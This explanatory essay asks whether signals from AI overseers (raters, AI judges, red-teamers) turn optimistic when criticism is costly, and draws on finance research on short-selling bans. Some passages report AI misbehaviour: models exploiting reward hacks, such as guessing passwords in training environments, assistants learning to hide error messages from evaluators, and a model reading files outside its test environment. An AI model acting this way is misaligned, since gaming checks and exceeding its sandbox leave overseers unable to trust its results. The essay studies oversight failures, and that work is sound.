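# Do overseers' signals drift optimistic when criticism is costly or unrewarded?

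## What overseers' signals are and how criticism goes missing

People who train and test AI systems rely on judgements of the systems' work. For example, a paid rater may prefer one answer to another, a second AI model may mark code as correct, or an outside tester may report how safeguards failed. Such a judgement is an overseer's signal if somebody uses it to train the system or to decide whether to release or restrict it. The signal is optimistic if, on average, it rates the work as better than it is. In stock markets, prices can run too high when pessimists have no way to act on their views. Whether AI oversight has the same asymmetry is an open question. Critics of AI systems may also lose something by speaking up, or gain nothing by it, which would leave a record that includes praise but omits their objections.

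People also stay silent about a smudge on someone's face. *"Just Letting You Know…" Underestimating Others' Desire for Constructive Feedback* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot study on a university campus. Researchers handed out surveys at lunchtime with a red marker line across the nose, chocolate on the face or smudged lipstick. They first asked each person a few questions so that the person had to look at them. Of 212 people, 155 said afterwards that they had noticed the mark, but only four had mentioned it. When the survey asked the others why not, 37% of the comments concerned consequences for the speaker, such as seeming rude, and 40% concerned consequences for the researcher, such as embarrassment. 9% of participants did not want to make the effort. Only 3% of comments mentioned that speaking up might help the researcher.

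The other 57 people said that they had not noticed anything. Abi-Esber and her co-authors doubt it, given how obvious the marks were, and suspect that some of the 57 were avoiding an awkward conversation. From the outside there is no telling. (Data in other papers by one of the study's authors, Francesca Gino, later came under challenge. Her three co-authors state on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data, that she neither collected nor analysed any for this paper, and that their audit found no problem that would change how to read the results.)

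### The signals and their uses

A preference label is a rater's statement that one of two AI answers is better. Labels are mainly used to train a reward model to score answers, and those scores are then used to train another model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists, among the strong assumptions behind this method, that human raters recognise good performance when they see it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) points out that safety classifiers, benchmarks and tests by hired attackers also rely on human judgements. It cites a review of the major work on training from human feedback, which found that most methodology sections did not report how often raters agreed with one another.

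An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict or score on another model's work. Its verdicts are cheap, so developers use them for large benchmarks, continuous monitoring and, in some training methods, in place of human labels. An AI critic describes specific faults instead of giving a score. Red-teaming means attacking or probing a system to find its failures, and a red-team report describes what the attackers found.

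All of these appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the models in September. Crowd workers supplied preference choices, safety evaluations and adversarial tests. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, read records of the training runs and flagged episodes of cheating. Outside evaluators tested versions of the model, and their findings informed the decision to launch. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, compared a draft of Anthropic's alignment findings with the company's internal discussions and wrote a critique, which Anthropic published to give the public extra assurance. OpenAI has sought assurance from outside organisations. In November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

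The effect of an optimistic error depends on how the overseer's signal is used. In training, the error shapes the next model. In a release decision, it allows a faulty model to be released, and in a public report, it reaches people, most of whom can't check it.

### Three reasons for silence

Sometimes a critic sees a flaw but keeps quiet because speaking up could bring retaliation, lost business, legal risk or a penalty for false alarms. Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* summarises a study in which employees explained why they had kept quiet at work. They most often mentioned fear of being seen in a bad light and of damaging valued relationships; some also thought speaking up was futile or feared punishment. Of those who felt uncomfortable about raising an issue, 74% reported that colleagues who knew about it felt uncomfortable too. Silence from several colleagues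 is therefore poor evidence that they all looked and found nothing wrong.

In a milder case, the critique by Claude Mythos 5 noted that Anthropic had internally grouped one reported incident with two other observations, which the published text covered only in aggregate. Anthropic answered that it needed third parties' approval to describe them, and that it considered neither as concerning as the incident it did report. It knew about the observations but left out the details because of an obligation to others.

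Criticism may also be missing because overseers aren't rewarded for looking for problems. A rater who earns the same fee for a hasty label as for a careful one has little reason to run the code or check the citation. This is harder to detect than suppression, because the rater never formed an objection that an investigator could later find.

The overseer may also have missed the flaw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a human evaluator who believes that a robot has grasped a ball when it has not, so the feedback rewards the appearance of a grasp. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software for a user while the evaluator sees only part of what happens on the machine. If the evaluator takes a log without error messages as a sign of success, training teaches the assistant to hide error messages.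 The paper proves that feedback based on such partial views can lead to deceptive behaviour.

The evaluator in that example is honest, has nothing to fear and may be very well paid, but the signal is still too high. Inability is therefore an alternative to any explanation based on incentives. When inability is the cause, protecting critics or paying them more will not be enough to correct the optimism.

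In practice, inability and lack of effort overlap. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an experiment in which human evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in AI-written summaries, and says that evaluators who lack time, attention or care can miss things as if they were unable to see them. A recent failure at Anthropic involved both. The company found that about half of its training environments for computer use either rewarded hacks (ways of earning the reward that the designers had not intended) or made them possible. Some of these environments showed the model a login screen without giving it the password, and so rewarded it for guessing.

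Anthropic's earlier checks had let these environments through because the older models doing the checking were not capable enough to find certain hacks, and because nobody had rechecked old environments after the checks improved. The company then found that weaker models could catch more of the hacks if they had much more computing time and better instructions, so some of the apparent inability was due to limited searching. A fair test in such cases is whether the same overseer would have reported the flaw with more time, money or protection.

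### Bias and drift

Let S be the signal and Q the true quality of the work, on the same scale. A one-off optimistic bias is a positive gap, S − Q, that stays the same size, while drift is a gap that grows over time.

A constant bias causes fewer problems than drift. A judge who always marks five points too high still ranks systems correctly and shows improvements at their true size, and anyone who knows about the five points can subtract them. Drift distorts the trend, so scores can stay at 80 for three years while true quality falls from 75 to 70 to 65.

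Missing criticism is enough to bias overseers' signals, but the signals drift only if something keeps increasing that bias. Criticism may become harder or riskier each year, or the work may adapt to what its judges reward. AI training is a likely source of such adaptation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback optimises AI-written research to look correct to human reviewers, so the remaining errors are those reviewers are unlikely to catch, and that continued optimisation could make them increasingly hard to spot. This is a forecast, and the paper grants that many errors in current models' research are still relatively easy to catch.

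*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how drift would look during a training run. The model learns to produce answers that score well but become less useful. The reward curves look healthy throughout, and people discover the decline only in a review after release, because the careful human evaluation that would expose it is not done during training. A gap can also widen without such gaming if the checker stays the same while the model it checks improves, as roughly happened with the older models that screened Anthropic's environments.

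Some false signals involve no critic, so incentives to object don't explain them. *Evaluation Blindness* also reports a one-line mistake in a widely used training library that corrupted the model's updates while the usual measure of training progress kept improving.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a real flaw that the overseer does not flag. A false alarm is a flaw reported where there is none. Suppose a judge examines 100 items, 80 of them sound and 20 flawed. It passes about 96% of the sound items and catches a quarter of the flawed ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found similar rates when it tested AI judges on feedback about 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid outputs but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

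| | Judge passes it | Judge flags it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound items | 77 | 3 (false alarms) | 80 |
| Flawed items | 15 (misses) | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The judge is right on 82 of 100 items, only two more than if it had passed everything. It misses three quarters of the flaws, and a reader who takes its verdicts at face value will believe that 92% of the work is sound when only 80% is.

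The excess of 12 points is the 15 misses minus the 3 false alarms. More generally, write q for the share of items that are sound, m for the share of flawed items that the judge misses and f for the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. The pass rate is then

P = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)m,

and the signal overstates quality by (1 − q)m − qf. It follows that a judge can miss most flaws without being optimistic overall, provided that it raises enough false alarms.

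Human experts can come close to that balance. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in the system's output and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. At these rates, experts judging the 80 sound and 20 flawed items would produce about 11 misses and 8 false alarms, overstating the number of sound items by only 3. If just 5 items in 100 were flawed, the same experts would produce about 3 misses and 9 or 10 false alarms, and their signal would be too pessimistic. Whether a signal is too optimistic or too pessimistic therefore depends on how common flaws are as well as on the judge's temperament.

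A single accuracy figure hides most of this, and sometimes it also hides damage to the reward signal. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted preference labels and trained reward models on them. The reward signal fell by half once between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, but the standard accuracy measure, how often the reward model picks the preferred answer of a pair, barely changed.

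### Five questions for each case

Missing criticism is a problem in finance, auditing, online ratings and AI, which otherwise have little in common. Five questions make them comparable: who could see the flaws, what critics lost or gained by speaking up, what rule combined the judgements, whether readers corrected for silence, and whether there was an independent measure of the truth.

Asking who could see a flaw helps distinguish overseers who were unable to report it from those who had incentives not to. Anthropic reports that external evaluators, rather than its own internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents, including one in which a model read files outside the closed test environment. If an overseer could not see a flaw, their silence about it is not evidence of pressure. Both penalties and rewards for criticism matter, because penalizing false alarms encourages overseers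 to miss real flaws, while rewarding every reported flaw can encourage false alarms.

The rule for combining judges' verdicts can discard criticism that one of them voiced. Suppose three judges have the error rates in the table and err independently. If two of the three must object before an item fails, they catch about 3 of the 20 flaws, fewer than one judge would catch alone. If a single objection is enough, they catch about 12, but false alarms rise to about 9, compared with 3 for one judge. The single-objection rule will help less if the judges share blind spots.

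Correcting for silence means allowing for the criticism that was probably withheld when one reads a signal. With known error rates this is simple algebra, since the formula for the pass rate turns round into

q = (P − m) / (1 − f − m).

For the table, this gives (0.92 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.0375 − 0.75) = 0.80, the true share of sound items. But a reader who guesses that the judge misses only half of the flaws gets 91%, barely below the uncorrected 92%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds judges' error rates into the estimate in a related way, and notes that most existing pipelines either treat the AI judge's verdicts as true or apply rough fixes.

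People do not reliably allow for withheld information by instinct either. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or keep quiet. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Receivers should therefore have treated silence as bad news, but many were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

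Such feedback has to be checked against a measure of the truth that does not come from the overseers. Planted errors provide one, and so does a later event that settles the question, such as a bankruptcy or a failure in use. Without such a measure, nobody can compute the gap between signal and quality, and a rising score may reflect better work or just fewer objections.

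## Why blocked pessimists can raise a share price

Anyone who thinks a share is underpriced can buy it, but someone who thinks it is overpriced can simply sell it only if they already own it, and most investors own very few of the shares on the market. Everyone else has to sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and later buying one back to return to the lender. An investor who sells a borrowed share at 100 and buys it back at 70 keeps 30, less fees. If the price rises to 150 instead, they lose 50, and because a price can keep rising, the potential loss has no limit.

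### What gets in a short seller's way

The short seller must first find an owner who will lend. *Short Sale Constraints and Overpricing* (Lamont, 2005) explains that no central market exists for borrowing shares, so the search can be difficult or fail. The borrower also pays a fee. *Optimists, pessimists and stock prices* (Daniel, Klos and Rottke, 2023) counts a share as hard to borrow if the fee is above 1% a year. About 9% of American shares were hard to borrow in 2000–01, and almost half were in 2023. In extreme cases the fee exceeds 1,000% a year.

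The lender can recall the share at any time. A short seller who finds no other lender must then buy it back at the current price, perhaps a week before the bad news they expected comes out. Most mutual funds do not sell short, and governments often restrict short selling after a crash.

Short sellers also face hostility that buyers don't. Lamont's longer chapter, also called *Short Sale Constraints and Overpricing*, reports that the New York Stock Exchange introduced special rules in November 1917, partly for fear that the Kaiser would send agents to drive prices down. In 1995 Malaysia's Finance Ministry proposed mandatory caning for short sellers. Companies have sued short sellers and hired private investigators to look into them, and some short sellers have reportedly received death threats.

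### Miller's argument

In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that such obstacles raise prices. Bart and Masse (1981) summarise his argument in *Divergence of Opinion and Risk*, writing that the price reflects the expectations of only the most optimistic minority of potential investors. Miller restated his reasoning in a chapter of *Short Selling* (2004), edited by Frank Fabozzi.

Investors disagree about what a share is worth, and the company has issued a fixed number of shares. Each investor wants only a limited quantity. If the optimists together want at least as many shares as exist, they end up owning them all, and the price settles at what the least optimistic of these owners will pay. The pessimists own none, and the price is the same whether they think the share is slightly overpriced or worthless.

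A relatively small group of optimists can raise a share price. Miller imagines a company with 10 million shares. If every buyer takes 100 shares, 100,000 enthusiasts can hold the whole company, no matter how many other investors disagree with them. Miller compares this to the art market, where one rich admirer can set the price of a picture of a soup can even if most people would pay very little for it.

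The argument fails with short selling because short selling adds to the supply of shares. The buyer of a borrowed share owns a real share, while the lender still counts the share as part of their holdings. Short sellers can therefore keep supplying shares until the optimists have as many as they want.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Five investors value a share at 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140. At a price p each wants to hold (value − p) shares, and 20 shares exist. With short selling, a negative number is a short position, so all five opinions count:

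(60 + 80 + 100 + 120 + 140) − 5p = 20, which gives p = 96.

At that price the two pessimists are short 36 and 16 shares, and the other three hold 4, 24 and 44. The price is a little below the average valuation of 100 because investors want a discount for holding more shares.

A ban on short selling changes the pessimists' −36 and −16 to zero, so at a price of 96 the other investors want 72 shares and there are only 20. Darrell Duffie, one of the finance professors polled by the Kent Clark Center, makes the general point that cutting off each investor's demand at zero shifts total demand upwards. The price has to rise to 120 before demand falls to 20. The investor who values the share at 140 then holds all 20 shares, and even the investor with the average opinion no longer holds any.

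| Investors' valuations | Shares issued | Price with short selling | Price without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 80, 100, 120, 140 | 20 | 96 | 120 |
| 20, 60, 100, 140, 180 | 20 | 96 | 160 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 20 | 96 | 96 |
| 60, 80, 100, 120, 140 | 200 | 60 | 60 |

Doubling the spread of opinion leaves the price at 96 if pessimists can sell short, but raises it to 160 if they can't, even though the average opinion is the same. If everyone agrees on 100, nobody wants to sell short and the ban changes nothing, so this kind of overpricing needs both disagreement and a limit on short selling. But these are not always enough. In the last row, the company has issued 200 shares, which is more than the optimists can buy, so the price has to fall to 60 to bring in nearly everyone, and the ban again has no effect.

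A cost for shorting can have part of the effect of a ban. If short sellers in the first row had to pay a fee of 10 a share, the price would be 100, and with a fee of 20 it would be 105. In a simpler example from Lamont, a share is worth $100 and costs $1 to short, so nobody gains by shorting it until the price passes $101. If the $1 is charged every day, a short seller profits only if the price falls by more than $1 a day, so the share can stay far too expensive for a long time without offering anyone an easy profit.

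The example exaggerates how much short selling happens. Its pessimists sell 52 borrowed shares in a company that has issued 20, whereas Miller's chapter in Fabozzi cites a median of 0.82% of a company's shares sold short in America in 1993. Miller concludes that real markets are close to the case with no short selling. The low figure could also mean that few people thought the shares were overpriced, which weakens it as evidence.

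Daniel and colleagues point out that the unconstrained price, here 96, is correct only if the optimists' and pessimists' errors cancel. If the share in the first row is worth 130, the ban brings the price closer to that value. Daniel and colleagues also find that short sellers seem to lose money over longer horizons than earlier studies examined, so pessimists can be as mistaken as anyone else.

Miller gives another reason to expect errors on the high side, which would apply even if short selling were free. A broker who discovers that a share is underpriced can recommend it to every client and earn commission on the orders. A broker who discovers that a share is overpriced can interest only the few clients who own it. None of them will welcome the news, and some bought the share on the same broker's advice. The broker's firm may also hope to win business from the company. People therefore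 gain less from finding bad news than good news, and presumably look for it less.

### Paying more than anyone thinks a share is worth

In Miller's account, the price is at most what some optimist thinks the share is worth. Harrison and Kreps (1978) showed in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* that it can go higher, because a buyer may pay extra for the chance to sell later to someone who has become more optimistic than they are.

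Lamont illustrates this with two investors, A and B, who can both trade an index that will end at either 3,000 or 1,000, with equal odds. Both value it at 2,000 today. They disagree only about timing. A thinks news halfway through will reveal the final value, while B thinks nothing relevant will come out until the end. Each knows what the other believes.

If A takes the halfway news to be good, A values the index at 3,000 and buys it from B, who still values it at 2,000. If A takes the news to be bad, A's valuation drops to 1,000, and B, still at 2,000, buys it instead. Without short selling, the more optimistic of the two sets the price each time, so the halfway price will be either 3,000 or 2,000, which averages 2,500. Both are therefore willing to pay 2,500 today for something they agree is worth 2,000, because each expects to profit from the other's mistake.

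Harrison and Kreps work through a longer example, a share that may or may not pay a dividend each period. After a period without a dividend, the most optimistic investors think the share is worth 1.45 if held for ever, but it trades at 1.85. After a dividend, the figures are 1.91 and 2.08. (The paper prints the last number as 2.04, but its fraction, 27/13, comes to 2.08.) This premium need not arise if all investors hold the same beliefs. But Morris (1996), in *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, found that even small differences in initial beliefs produce large premiums while traders are still learning how much a company will pay out.

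### The objection from rational traders

Everybody in the market knows that short selling is restricted. Diamond and Verrecchia (1987), in *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information*, argue that sensible traders will therefore allow for the bad news they are not hearing. They compare the market to a referendum in which people may vote yes or abstain, but not vote no. If the motion passes whenever yes votes outnumber no votes, the result is biased. The organisers can remove the bias by requiring a fixed number of yes votes, because every abstention then counts against the motion. Diamond and Verrecchia think a market adjusts in much the same way.

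In Diamond and Verrecchia's model, a share will turn out to be worth 1 or 0, with equal odds. Some traders know which, while others don't and trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A dealer quotes prices and, after each period, revises the estimated value based on what happened. In one of their examples, a trader turns up in half of the periods, half of the traders are informed, and half already own the share.

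With free short selling, a quiet period tells the dealer nothing and the estimate stays at 0.50. Under a ban, an informed trader who has bad news and no shares can only do nothing. Quiet periods go up from a half to five eighths of the total, sales go down from a quarter to an eighth, and silence becomes mildly bad news. The dealer now lowers the estimate to 0.45 after a quiet period. A purchase still raises it to 0.75 and a sale still lowers it to 0.25. Weighting each estimate by how often it occurs gives

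¼ × 0.75 + ⅛ × 0.25 + ⅝ × 0.45 = 0.50,

which is what the share is worth on average. The ban has not made the price too high.

The ban makes the price adjust more slowly. If the share is worthless, a short sale would have lowered the dealer's estimate to 0.25, but the absence of a trade lowers it only to 0.45. The dealer therefore needs more periods to learn that the share is worthless. Diamond and Verrecchia prove that a ban slows the price's response to both good and bad news, and that it slows the response to bad news more.

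An onlooker can still be misled by the list of past transactions. Nobody trades during a quiet period, so the dealer's drop to 0.45 is missing from the list and the last recorded price is too high, although no trader could have profited from this bias.

A cost that falls short of a ban can even make each remaining sale more informative, if it deters only traders who know nothing. In the example, a sale then lowers the estimate to 0.17 instead of 0.25. Diamond and Verrecchia think this is unlikely to be the main effect in practice, since most costs also deter some informed sellers.

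The two sides differ mainly over why investors disagree. Diamond and Verrecchia's traders disagree because some know more than others, so each has reason to learn from what the others do or fail to do. Miller's investors simply hold different opinions and stick to them. *Optimists, pessimists and stock prices* offers some evidence for Miller from an exercise that one of its authors has run with classes of economics PhD students. The students guessed the number of jelly beans in a jar, were told one another's guesses, and then guessed again. According to Daniel and colleagues, most students kept to their own view, and the second round of guesses was only slightly less spread out. They also think the evidence from share prices overwhelmingly supports Miller.

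*Short-sale constraints and stock returns* (Khan, 2024) reviews models in which a constraint can instead lower prices. In one of them, the constraint raises the price if it blocks people who sell short to share risk, but lowers it if it blocks people who trade on private information.

### How much to read into silence

Diamond and Verrecchia's dealer uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and the same sum works for any critic. Suppose that a piece of work has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw. A critic always sees the flaw if it is there but, for whatever reason, mentions it only 30% of the time, and never reports a flaw that does not exist. The critic says nothing. Silence can come about in two ways:

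- The work is flawed and the critic kept quiet: 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14.
- The work is sound: 0.80.

The probability of a flaw after silence is therefore 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.80), or about 15%, only a little below the 20% before it. A reader who takes silence to mean that someone checked and found no flaw would put the probability at 0%.

Over many such pieces of work, the critic objects to 6% and passes 94%. The reader who allows for the critic's silence correctly concludes that 20% are flawed, but cannot tell which of the uncriticised pieces are bad. The other reader concludes that 6% are flawed. The first reader reasons like the traders in Diamond and Verrecchia's market, and the second like those in Miller's.

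More critics help if they decide independently whether to speak. When five critics like this one all say nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to about 4%. If they all work for the same nervous employer and keep quiet for the same reason, it stays at about 15%.

To correct for silence, the reader also has to know how often the critic reports flaws, and that rate can change. Suppose 20% of work is flawed and the critic reports 60% of flaws. A careful reader correctly learns to assign a 9% chance of a flaw to work that drew no criticism. Then speaking up becomes riskier, and the critic reports only 30% of flaws, and later 10%. If the reader keeps correcting for silence with the old 9% figure, their estimate of the share of flawed work falls to about 15% and then 11%, although the true share is still 20%.

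### Judgements that nobody trades

Most of Miller's argument works without a market. Suppose the five investors are instead reviewers who would give a piece of work 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 points, and an editor publishes the average of the scores received. The average is 100 if all five reply, but 120 if the two harshest keep quiet. With the wider spread of opinion, from 20 to 180, the same two reviewers' silence raises the average to 140. If all five agree on 100, it makes no difference who keeps quiet. The pattern is the same as in the market, but the effect is smaller than in the wider case there, where the price rose to 160. This is because an average still gives some weight to the moderate reviewer, whereas the keenest buyer had priced out the moderate investor.

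Silence raises the average score only if critics stay silent more often than admirers. If the harshest and the kindest reviewer both stay silent, the average is still 100. Someone must also have noticed the flaws, or there is no pessimist to block. Harrison and Kreps's premium mostly does not apply to reviews, because a reviewer cannot resell a score to someone more enthusiastic.

Whether readers correct for the missing scores also matters. A dealer who misreads silence loses money to better-informed traders, and so has a strong reason to learn how much bad news is missing. Someone who reads a safety report or a table of scores seldom loses anything by being too trusting, and may not know how many critics stayed away. Such a reader is more like the onlooker with the list of past transactions than like the dealer, and also lacks the repeated feedback that many receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's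 disclosure game needed.

A short seller who is right makes money, so a ban on short selling holds back people who already want to act, and they will probably start trading if it is lifted. A reviewer on a flat fee earns nothing extra for being right, so protecting that reviewer may not lead to any more objections.

Unlike many judgements, a share price is eventually tested by whether the company pays dividends. People willing to lend the share to short sellers may also become easier to find. *Securities lending, shorting, and pricing* (Duffie, Gârleanu and Pedersen, 2002) models a share that is hard to borrow, and its price starts too high and is then expected to fall. Miller's mechanism alone therefore makes the price too high but doesn't move it steadily further from the truth. That would require disagreement to widen or objecting to become harder. These models also leave out work that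 adapts to its judges, as an AI system can in training.

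## Share prices when short selling was expensive or banned

Miller's argument is hard to test because nobody can observe what a share is truly worth. Instead, researchers mostly look for share prices that contradict each other, or check whether a share later does worse than similar ones, as it should if it was too expensive because pessimists could not sell it. With both methods, they have found severe overpricing among the few shares that many people wanted to short but could not easily borrow. Most bans and rule changes have had much smaller effects, or effects that researchers still dispute.

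### Palm and 3Com

On 2 March 2000, 3Com, a profitable computer networking company, sold the public a small part of Palm, its hand-held computer subsidiary. 3Com kept 95% of Palm and planned to give those shares to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Buying a 3Com share therefore meant buying about 1.5 Palm shares plus a stake in everything else 3Com owned, including more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

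Palm closed its first day at $95.06. At the exact ratio of 1.525, the Palm shares inside each 3Com share were worth about $145, so 3Com should have cost at least that much. Instead it fell from $104.13 to $81.81. Lamont, who studied the case with Richard Thaler, works out what this implied for the rest of 3Com:

81.81 − 1.525 × 95.06 ≈ −63 dollars a share,

or minus $22 billion for a set of profitable businesses.

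A trader could in principle buy one 3Com share, short 1.5 Palm shares and wait for the handover. The main risks were that the tax authority would refuse approval, which was unlikely, and that the lender would recall the Palm shares. But many investors could not borrow Palm shares at all, and those who could paid as much as 35% a year.

The calculation above shows that the two prices were inconsistent, but not which one was wrong. Option prices suggest that Palm was too expensive, rather than 3Com too cheap. From mid-March, traders could combine options on Palm to copy a short sale lasting until November, without borrowing shares. On 16 March, traders could in effect sell Palm this way at $39.12 a share, while the shares traded at $55.25.

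On 3 March, the day after Palm's shares went on sale, the *Wall Street Journal* ran two articles about the mispricing, and the *New York Times* and *USA Today* covered it too. But a reader who owned no Palm shares and could not borrow any had no way to sell them, and enough other people were willing to hold them at that price. In this case the error persisted even though any newspaper reader could have corrected for it.

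### Shares that were expensive to borrow

Palm was an extreme case during a boom in technology shares. Lamont and Charles Jones studied a larger sample from 1926 to 1933, when brokers lent certain shares on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange and the *Wall Street Journal* printed the rates every day. They collected these rates for an average of 90 actively traded shares a month. A share was added to the list when short sellers wanted to borrow more of it than the usual lenders could supply. A few cost more than 50% a year to borrow.

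In the year after a share joined the list, it returned 1% to 2% a month less than other shares of similar size, or 12% to 24% less in total. The comparison shares went through the general crash too, so the crash does not explain the gap. The fees do not fully explain it either, because short sellers could have paid them and still made a profit on average. Lamont concludes that something else must have made people unwilling to short, such as a cost that the published rates did not include. He also cites a study of shares that were expensive to borrow between 1999 and 2002, which found a similar shortfall.

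These figures cover a small and unusual group. Lamont stresses that large companies' shares are generally easy and cheap to borrow, so the results cannot be used to estimate how overpriced the whole market is.

### Companies that fought their critics

Lamont also followed 266 companies that, between 1977 and 2002, threatened short sellers, took action against them or accused them of lying or breaking the law. In the year after a company did so, its shares returned about 2% a month less than expected, which compounds to more than a fifth over the year. They continued to do badly in later years.

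One of these fights involved Solv-Ex, a company that claimed to have a cheap way of extracting oil from tar-laden sand. Short sellers called it a fraud. In February 1996 its managers wrote to shareholders suggesting that they ask their brokers for their share certificates, which would have taken the shares out of the lending market and forced short sellers to buy them back. The price rose from about $25 to $35 in less than three weeks. Solv-Ex later hired private investigators and sued a well-known short seller. By July 1997 the shares had fallen to $4.25 and left the exchange, and in 2000 a court ruled that the company had defrauded investors. Many of the other companies in these fights also turned out to be frauds.

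It is unclear how much of the overpricing the retaliation caused. Managers who attack their critics may already know that the shares are overpriced, in which case the attack is itself bad news. Lamont accepts this but argues that, if people could trade freely, the price would fall as soon as they heard the news, whereas these shares kept falling for years. This is a good argument that something impeded short selling, but it does not show that the lawsuits and investigators did, because the companies chose to fight and many were probably overpriced before they started. Even if retaliation did not raise the price, it was a useful warning sign, since the critics under attack were usually right.

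### Whether disagreement makes it worse

In Miller's argument, overpricing requires both disagreement among investors and a limit on short selling. Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu (2006) tested the two conditions together in *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* and found significant overvaluation among shares that met both, but no systematic overvaluation when either was missing.

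The same journal published the opposite result that year. Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis (2006), in *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns*, argue that earlier researchers had measured disagreement badly. A common measure is how widely analysts' profit forecasts for a company are scattered. But forecasts can be scattered because analysts disagree or because the company's profits are hard to predict. Doukas and his co-authors use a formula that separates the two:

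D = V(1 − ρ).

D is the scatter of the forecasts, V is the uncertainty about profits and ρ is the correlation between analysts' errors. If the analysts make the same mistakes, ρ is close to 1 and they hardly disagree, however large those mistakes are. If V doubles and ρ stays the same, the scatter doubles even though the analysts disagree no more than before.

Their sample has 35,782 yearly observations of American companies from 1983 to 2001. The fifth of shares with the most scattered forecasts returned 0.87% a month over the following year, against 1.28% for the least scattered fifth. This difference fits Miller's prediction, but it should also have been wider among small companies, whose shares are harder to borrow. It was 0.40 percentage points for the smallest companies and 0.43 for the largest. When Doukas and colleagues measured disagreement by 1 − ρ alone, shares with more disagreement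 had higher later returns, the reverse of Miller's prediction. They also point out that Boehme and his co-authors, who measured disagreement by trading volume, found low returns for hard-to-short shares even where volume was lowest.

They acknowledge a weakness in their own measure, which depends on analysts' errors that nobody knows until the company reports its profits. Analysts may also disagree more or less than the investors who set the price. One pattern in the same data fits Miller's argument better. Between 1995 and 2001, the most heavily shorted fifth of shares returned only 0.33% a month, against 1.72% for the least shorted fifth. So shares that attracted many short sellers did tend to be too expensive, but it is much less certain that disagreement was the cause.

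### The 2008 ban

All these studies compare shares that may differ in ways nobody measured. A sudden ban should give a cleaner test, because the rule changes while the companies stay the same. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) temporarily banned most short sales of nearly 1,000 financial companies' shares. *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2009) found that short selling of the large companies covered by the ban fell by about 77%, but that the ban did not appear to affect prices. It did make trading more expensive by widening the gap between buying and selling prices.

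The prices of the shares covered by the ban had risen sharply, but the government announced its rescue plan for the banks on the same day, which would have raised prices anyway. In a 2010 version of the paper, Boehmer and colleagues therefore looked at companies that joined the list later, when there was no rescue announcement, and found that their prices did not rise.

*Price Inflation and Wealth Transfer during the 2008 SEC Short-Sale Ban* (Harris, Namvar and Phillips, 2013) estimates, by contrast, that the ban inflated the prices of the shares it covered by 10% to 12%. It used the prices of shares outside the ban to estimate what the covered shares would otherwise have cost. The inflation disappeared about two weeks after the ban ended for companies whose shares had been falling before the ban, but lasted for companies whose shares had been rising.

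Other companies' shares may not reflect the value of a rescue aimed at banks, which weakens this estimate. An increase that outlasts the ban also looks more like a response to good news about the banks than an effect of silencing pessimists. The companies added later are better evidence, and they suggest that the ban had little or no effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict Miller, because owners could still sell during the ban, and many were pessimistic in September 2008.

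Other evidence is also mixed. *Short Sale Constraints, Divergence of Opinion and Asset Value* (Fellner and Theissen, 2011) reviews a study from Hong Kong, where traders may short only the shares on an official list. When the exchange added or removed shares, their prices moved in the direction Miller predicts. The paper also describes an experiment in which a large asset manager stopped lending a random selection of its shares, with no significant effect on prices. But the manager was only one of many possible lenders, so short sellers may have borrowed the shares from others.

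### What the American pilot can show

The SEC had run a much larger experiment a few years earlier, under a set of rules called Regulation SHO. Since 1938 the New York Stock Exchange had restricted short selling when prices were falling. If the last sale was at $28.05 and the best offer from a buyer was now $28.00, an owner could sell at $28.00, but under this "uptick rule" a short seller had to wait for someone to pay $28.05. From May 2005 to July 2007 the SEC suspended the rule, along with a weaker version on Nasdaq, for some of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. It ranked the companies by trading volume, picked every third one, and kept the restrictions for the other 2,000 or so.

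Black, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, compared the two groups before, during and after the pilot. They found no difference in returns or in the number of shares that traders had sold short. They also searched the business press and letters to the SEC, and found no sign that managers had objected to the pilot. If managers had feared an attack by short sellers, some would presumably have complained.

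The pilot is a poor test of Miller's argument because the rule it suspended barely constrained short sellers by then. The rule delayed short sales by minutes, which matters little to someone who expects a share to fall over several months. The smallest price step had shrunk from 12.5 cents to one cent, so short sellers rarely had to wait long for a slightly higher price, and some trading venues did not apply the rule at all. Miller's argument also predicts that lifting such a weak restriction would barely change prices.

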